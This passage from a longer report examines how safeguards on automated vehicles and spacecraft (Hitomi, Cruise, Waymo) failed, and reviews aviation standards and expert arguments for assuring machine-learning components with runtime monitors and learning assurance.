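After a planned turn, the Hitomi satellite's estimate of its own rotation stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour (a full turn in more than 16 hours), although the satellite was not rotating. Spaceflight 101's *Chain of onboard Failures responsible for sending Hitomi Observatory into Deathly Tumble* explains that the control system countered this nonexistent rotation and so caused a real one.

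Hitomi's reaction wheels built up momentum. Magnetic devices that should have removed it could not because the satellite was pointing in the wrong direction. As the wheels approached their limit, the computer entered safe hold, in which thrusters were to turn the solar panels towards the Sun. Normally the thrusters could easily have stopped the satellite's slow rotation, according to Spaceflight 101's *Japanese Hitomi X-Ray Observatory declared Lost, Post-Mortem Investigation begins*.

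Ground controllers had changed the thruster settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that altered its balance, but the new settings were wrong. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that the small thruster firings meant to slow the satellite's rotation made it faster, and parts of the satellite broke off.

Facing the Sun was a suitable safe state. The monitoring failed first, because the satellite did not check its rotation estimate against its sun sensors. According to The Register (2016), the designers had left these sensors out of fault detection because their field of view was only 20 degrees and they might have raised false alarms. This decision removed an independent check. The faulty response did far more damage than the monitoring error.

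The Register also reports that there was no documentation or operational plan for changing the thruster settings after the boom was in place, and that the contractor and the agency did not share the technical details of the change. The new settings altered the backup controller, so engineers should have tested them before use. For example, they could have fired each thruster briefly while the satellite was in radio contact and compared the measured rotation with the predicted one. Safe hold could also have monitored the spin and stopped firing when it increased. The satellite would still have been in trouble, but a slow tumble might have left the operators time to act.

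### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its perception software included learned networks, but it is unclear whether a network or a hand-written rule caused the decisive error in this case.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the technical causes for Cruise, found that the taxi could not have predicted this. According to Carrier Management (2024), the taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. It then classified the impact as a side collision and moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). It could instead have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

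The taxi correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Afterwards, its software did not classify or track her feet and lower legs as a person, although they stayed visible in a side camera until the final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi miscalculated its location and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance.

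The taxi's response worked as designed. After a minor scrape in traffic, pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane. But any movement is dangerous with a person under the car, so choosing the right safe state depended on the monitor correctly identifying what the car had hit. A more cautious rule would keep the taxi where it is if it was tracking a person just before an impact and cannot find that person afterwards, because the person may be underneath.

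The commissioned reports call for some caution. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, had both Cruise and GM as clients. The firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. This matters less for Exponent's technical findings, which were damaging to the company that paid for them.

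California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, the department claimed that Cruise had failed to disclose that its car moved forward after the initial impact.

### The Waymo stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which also use learned networks, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a taxi first sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it can proceed. A minute's delay to one taxi is a nuisance at worst, but that evening many taxis were waiting at once.

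The company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026), gives the following figures for noon to 11 p.m.:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Taxis that spent time in the affected area | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help | 1,593 |
| Share of these stops that ended with the taxi driving on by itself | over 96% |

Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the number of stops does not measure how often dark signals stranded taxis. Waymo reported earlier, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its taxis had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

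The taxis coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A simple calculation shows why a queue of this kind can get out of hand quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, most taxis wait a few seconds. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The growth slows only when so many taxis are waiting that few are left to ask. (These figures are invented. At a city hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to taxis.)

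*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the waiting taxis affected emergency services and public transport. One taxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. Stopped taxis also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

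The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending trips did not clear the streets, because the taxis still had to park or drive back to a depot through the same congestion.

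SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the March 2026 hearing at which Waymo apologised. It reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and only 829 taxis were in the area. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4% of stops.

### When many machines stop together

A designer who assesses one taxi at a time will badly underestimate this danger. If each of 829 taxis were stuck for one minute in every 1,000, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more being stuck at once would be about 1 in 50 million. But a blackout affects all the taxis, so they do not get stuck independently. The taxis also share remote help, and a disaster that cuts the mobile network could remove it just when every taxi needs it.

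Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the taxis also blocked other taxis, so clearing them could require moving particular ones first. This is hard if the software and the remote workers treat each vehicle separately.

A fleet therefore needs a safe state of its own. The company could limit how many taxis may wait on one street, send them to the kerb before they request help, and withdraw the fleet before the queue grows. Waymo took the last of these steps on 18 November 2026, when it suspended service across the Bay Area during a storm (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). But withdrawing a fleet requires clear roads and time, which an earthquake might not allow. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues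 that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its taxis ask for confirmation less often. This shortens the queue but removes some human checks, and the company has not published enough data to show whether its taxis cross dark signals as safely without them. At the hearing, it also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first.

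No regulator seems to have published a finding on the cause of the stoppages, but the rules have changed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that local officials can issue electronic orders to keep driverless cars out of an area, and that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline. According to Digital Policy Alert, the DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July. In a letter to the whole industry that month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

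Three days after the new rules took effect, driverless cars stalled in traffic again, this time among more than 100,000 people at the 4 July fireworks, a situation where a system for marking blackouts does not help. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some ran out of battery power and that tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them.

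### Monitor, response or safe state

The table separates the faults in the five cases. "Partly" means the vehicle used learned networks but its safeguards may have followed hand-written rules.

| Case | Learned? | Monitor | Response | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Adjusted itself, but not trained | Gain changer disabled by oscillation | Gain stayed too high | No automatic safe state involved |
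| Qantas 72 | No | Accepted false angle of attack | Worked as designed | Lower nose suits a real stall |
| Hitomi | No | False rotation, no check against sun sensors | Thrusters increased the spin | Facing the Sun was suitable |
| Cruise | Partly | Mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | Worked as designed | Pulling over was wrong with a person underneath |
| Waymo | Partly | Asked for help too often for the staff available | Help came late | Waiting in traffic blocked others |

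Investigators found no case among the five in which a neural network issued a dangerous command and an independent safeguard failed to stop it. The cases therefore provide evidence about safeguards, but little evidence about how often learned controllers require them to intervene. The Cruise collision comes closest to the problem specific to learned systems, because the choice of response depended on perception software that nobody could fully verify.

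The Cruise taxi should have stayed where it was, while the Waymo taxis should have cleared the road. A fixed rule to stop in place would have prevented the dragging but would make a blackout worse, and a fixed rule to pull over would help in a blackout but would not have prevented the dragging. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the safeguard needs information about the vehicle's surroundings, and it may still choose wrongly.

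### Better safeguards or fewer

Defenders of automatic safeguards can reply that these cases are reasons to improve safeguards rather than remove them. An accident report about a safeguard that did harm leaves out the times it helped. Removing the A330's protection would have prevented the injuries on Flight 72 but left every other A330 without stall protection. Airbus corrected the algorithm and kept the protection. With correct thruster settings, the same safe hold on Hitomi would probably have led to a routine recovery.

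The reply is persuasive for those two cases, where the faults were specific and testable. It is weaker when each repair covers only the last accident, as the 4 July stoppages suggest. Repairs also add software, which can fail in new ways. Sometimes the best repair is to remove an automatic action. For example, a taxi that has hit a person could be barred from moving until someone has checked underneath it.

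Designers can make a safeguard less likely to cause harm by testing its response on the real machine and by having it check, while it acts, whether the danger is decreasing. Hitomi could have used its spin rate for this check. The Cruise taxi would have needed a sensor that could detect a person under the car.

### Why accident reports give no failure rate

Accident reports cover failures serious enough to investigate, but they usually omit the denominator of a failure rate, such as the total hours of operation, activations or emergencies. The same five reports of harmful activations could come from 50 activations or five million.

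These five cases were also selected to show different ways to fail, so they are not evidence that monitors fail more often than responses. They cannot be pooled either, because an X-15 flight and an hour of taxi service are not comparable opportunities for failure.

For the Qantas 72 accident, the failure rate can be estimated because the total flight hours are known. Australian Aviation quotes the ATSB as saying that this was the only known pitch-down caused by the design limitation in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. If conditions were similar throughout, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in six million hours. This bound applies to the old algorithm, which Airbus has replaced.

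The accident looks extremely rare when counted per flight hour, but it may have been quite likely when counted per fault of this kind. In its interim report, the ATSB identified two other occasions on which a unit behaved in a similar way without an upset. The protection therefore caused harm in one of three known cases, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

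Most of Waymo's counts are confidential. The city does not know how long most of the 1,593 stops lasted or where they happened. It has asked the commission to make such data public so it can see which stops blocked fire stations, hospitals and evacuation routes.

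## What standards bodies and assurance experts accept

Regulators must decide whether to approve machines with unknown failure rates, so they rely partly on expert judgement. Standards, official guidance and consensus reports record that judgement. The value of a committee's agreement depends partly on who took part and how they settled their differences.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for runtime assurance. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision made some uses on crewed aircraft possible. ASTM's committees include manufacturers, users and government staff, who vote on each draft and must consider every objection that comes with written reasons.

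The standard divides the system into parts. The example is a survey drone that must stay out of a no-fly zone.

| Part | Task | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without full verification | Neural network that plans the route from camera images |
| Inputs | Supply the safeguards with data that engineers have verified | Position from an approved satellite receiver |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's state with set boundaries | Checks whether the drone can still turn before the zone |
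| Switch | Selects whose command reaches the aircraft | Passes the network's command or the recovery command |
| Recovery functions | Bring the aircraft to a safe condition | Turn back or, if that fails, open a parachute |

A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. The complex function can then meet a lower standard, but only if it cannot interfere with the other parts, for example by overwriting the monitor's memory or using up its processor time. Sharing a sensor can also undermine the separation, as it would if the monitor calculated the drone's position from the same camera the network uses.

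A person may act as the complex function or a recovery function, so the same scheme fits Auto GCAS. The standard leaves the integration of hardware and software to other documents. According to the standard, the architecture does not suit every system.

### Which learned models the new rules would admit

F3269 covers the safeguards around a learned component, but the standard for developing the component itself is still unfinished. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, aviation authorities and universities, to write it as a single text with two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). That August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members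 to comment too. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

Aviation engineers grade equipment by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). The table shows how much the main documents allow.

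| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning methods | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Supervised | Up to level C |
| EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Assisting people and working with them |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposal from June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning | Adds operation with little or no human involvement |
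| FAA roadmap | Strategy without detailed rules | Models that stay fixed in service come first | Low-risk functions come first |

The first issue of ED-324 explicitly excludes learning in service, consistent with the regulators' initial preference for frozen models. EASA (2026) announced that Issue 03 would also cover reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, but engineers can freeze a network trained by reinforcement learning before it flies. Neither that announcement nor the paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities mentions learning in service. A controller that adapts in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15, therefore has no clear route to civil approval under any of these documents.

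Further steps will take years. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes NPA 2025-07 as a general framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to individual areas of aviation. The ED-324 committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, and EUROCAE expects an analysis by June 2027 of what the standard would need for this. Makers of balancing robots are waiting for their own standard, ISO 25785-1.

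Bezzecchi and colleagues report that ED-324 excludes levels A and B because its committee, which works by consensus, could not agree on guidance for them. A consensus draft tends to contain what no influential group will block, so the exclusion is weak evidence about what networks can safely do at those levels. It does show that the committee knew of no argument that would persuade enough of its members.

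According to slides from FAA (2024), the FAA began writing its roadmap in May 2023, held two discussions with industry and three internal reviews, and released it in August 2024. The agency now works out detailed requirements through individual applications. The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that uses a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. It is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its existing rules. (One of Bezzecchi's co-authors, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.) The agreement is a precedent for networks that give advice, but one that moves the control surfaces would need much stronger evidence.

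### Guarding a component that nobody trusts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have long worked on the assurance of critical computer systems. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), written as part of a DARPA-supported project, presents their own argument rather than a committee's. It distinguishes three ways to make a system dependable: avoiding faults, tolerating them by correcting errors before they cause a failure, and managing failures so that the system fails safely and can recover.

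To avoid faults to the standard of one failure in a billion demands, engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works as well as testing. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding currently infeasible for learned components, and they call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They therefore rely mainly on tolerating faults, using simpler systems to guard the learned component and assuming as little as possible about its behaviour in the safety argument. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of unknown quality in much the same way.

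Even a well-guarded component can be part of an unsafe system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many complex systems fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each meet their requirements, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. The Waymo stoppages, in which many cautious taxis needed remote help at the same time, fit this description.

### Seeking evidence about the component itself

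EASA's guidance takes the opposite approach and centers on learning assurance, the planned work that gives engineers enough confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Engineers define the conditions in which the network will operate, collect data that represent them, keep separate sets for training and testing, and record how they produced each version. They then check that the network performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the training computer.

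EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new inputs than on test inputs. A simple bound of this kind is

*p* ≤ *k*/*n* + √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)),

where *p* is the true error rate, *k* is the number of errors on *n* independent test inputs, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If a network makes no serious error on 100,000 images, the formula with *δ* = 0.05 shows only that its error rate is below about 0.39%. A sharper formula for the case without errors gives 0.003%, or one in about 33,000. Both formulas assume that the network does not change after the test, which is a practical reason why regulators prefer frozen models. They also assume that the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet. Consecutive frames of one video are not, because they show almost the same scene.

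The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Looking at only one can be misleading. For example, a network that measures an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line might be wrong by 10 metres on 10 of 10,000 images. Those errors would add only one centimetre to its average error, but any of them might steer the aircraft off the runway.

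Bloomfield and Rushby welcome work that makes AI more reliable, but they do not regard it as assurance unless it justifies a limit on how often the system will fail. They also criticise such work for often failing to assess realistically what harm a system could do and how much confidence is needed. A defender of this work can reply that a runtime guard helps only if it can recognise the danger and has a safe alternative. For example, an aircraft landing without a pilot needs a good steering command even if its main controller has failed.

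### When the guard has to see

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. At 70 metres per second, with its path 2 degrees off the centre line, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 2.4 metres a second and would go from the centre to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in about nine seconds. A guard can detect the drift without a camera by comparing an accurate satellite position with the surveyed position of the runway. But a van that has just driven onto the runway isn't in any survey, so a guard against hitting it needs a sensor that can detect it.

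That guard may need a neural network of its own. Suppose the main network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the aircraft is allowed to miss only one in a billion. The guard must then catch all but one in a million of the obstacles that the main network misses. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need the guard to catch about three million of those obstacles without a failure. Collecting that many would take about three billion encounters, as many as testing the two networks as a single system.

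A simple guard avoids this burden because engineers can analyse how it works, but a neural network guard lacks this advantage. Staging encounters that the main network is known to miss would shorten the tests but, like simulation, would not cover unforeseen misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for many physical systems need AI to perceive their surroundings, and they propose building these guards in layers. The first guard may use some AI, but simpler or different systems guard it, and the last layer is conventional software. To reduce the trust placed in AI perception, they suggest using diverse methods, having the AI produce explanations that can be checked, and dividing the operating conditions into very small domains.

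For example, a radar might detect that something is on the runway without identifying it. This is an easier task, but the radar may also stop the aircraft for a harmless metal plate. Or the network could mark the runway's edges in the image, and ordinary software could check that they are the right distance apart. Seen from 300 metres, a runway 45 metres wide should fill about 8.6 degrees of the view. This check would reject an impossible pair of edges but accept a wrong pair that happened to be the right distance apart.

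A guard alone is therefore most convincing when it can measure the danger directly, as with a geofence or an altitude floor, or when engineers can check every possible input, as they did for the collision-avoidance safety nets. When the guard has to recognise objects, adding layers reduces the need to trust AI but may not remove it. If that need remains, engineers must have evidence about at least one learned component.

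### Combining both in the runway study

GE engineers studied a system of this kind for the FAA. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical aircraft with cameras on its nose and both wings. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer. The paper covers a version that a pilot can override and one that runs without human involvement.

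The safety argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards do not fit:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the aircraft really needs.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond the specification causes no unacceptable harm.

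Innocuity is particularly hard to show for a network, because training can produce behaviour that nobody specified or noticed. Paul and colleagues therefore connect evidence about the network, such as its accuracy, robustness and training data, to the hazards for the whole aircraft. They also place a requirement on the flight management system that receives the estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two approaches, and in their terms such an argument gives the learned component partial credit.

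Partial credit can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose regulators accept one dangerous misalignment in 100,000 landings. If the network worked alone, engineers would need about 300,000 test landings without a failure for 95% confidence. If a conventional check stops 99% of the network's errors, the network may err once in 1,000 landings, and about 3,000 test landings would be enough. This reduction is possible only if engineers can establish the 99% by analysis or by staging errors. Testing the check on natural errors would require about 300 of them, which would take about 300,000 landings.

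Paul and colleagues assigned level A to the system for research purposes, after applying their method to a level D case in earlier work. They chose the system from four candidates using a points system that gave heavy weight to complexity and publishability and zero weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence. The study therefore shows how engineers might build a level A argument, but not that any network has satisfied one. Paul and colleagues call for further work on robustness and practicality, and their report does not represent FAA policy. The first issue of ED-324 could not be used for this system because it goes no higher than level C.

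### What the National Academies committee concludes

A committee of invited experts wrote the National Academies report as a consensus study, and outside reviewers checked it before publication. The committee treats safety as a matter of degree. It defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe if its risk is below what society tolerates. That level depends on companies, regulators and the public as well as engineers, and it differs between, for example, commercial and military flights.

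Commercial aviation sets a very high safety standard. In 2022, the fatality risk on jet aircraft was 0.11 per million flights, so a person taking one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before being in a fatal accident. That figure covers the risk from everything on the aircraft, so the risk allowed for a learned component must be smaller.

The committee explains that engineers usually defend a design with a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable. The argument is valid only if the machine works in conditions similar to those its designers considered, so the committee's earlier finding that networks often fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs is also a problem for the safety case. The committee also points to ISO 21448, a standard for dangers that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. The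 Cruise taxi met such a situation when it pulled over with a person underneath.

The committee calls for research that brings machine learning and safety engineering closer together, including better ways to test learned components and detect unfamiliar inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby's own argument leads them to a partly similar list, which includes new methods of hazard analysis for AI, layered checking at run time, assurance for AI perception, and a better understanding of human and machine cognition. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reviews verification methods for aircraft, also describes uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence. These groups draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. But they reached it through different arguments,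 and perception is a weak point both in guarding learned components and in assuring them.
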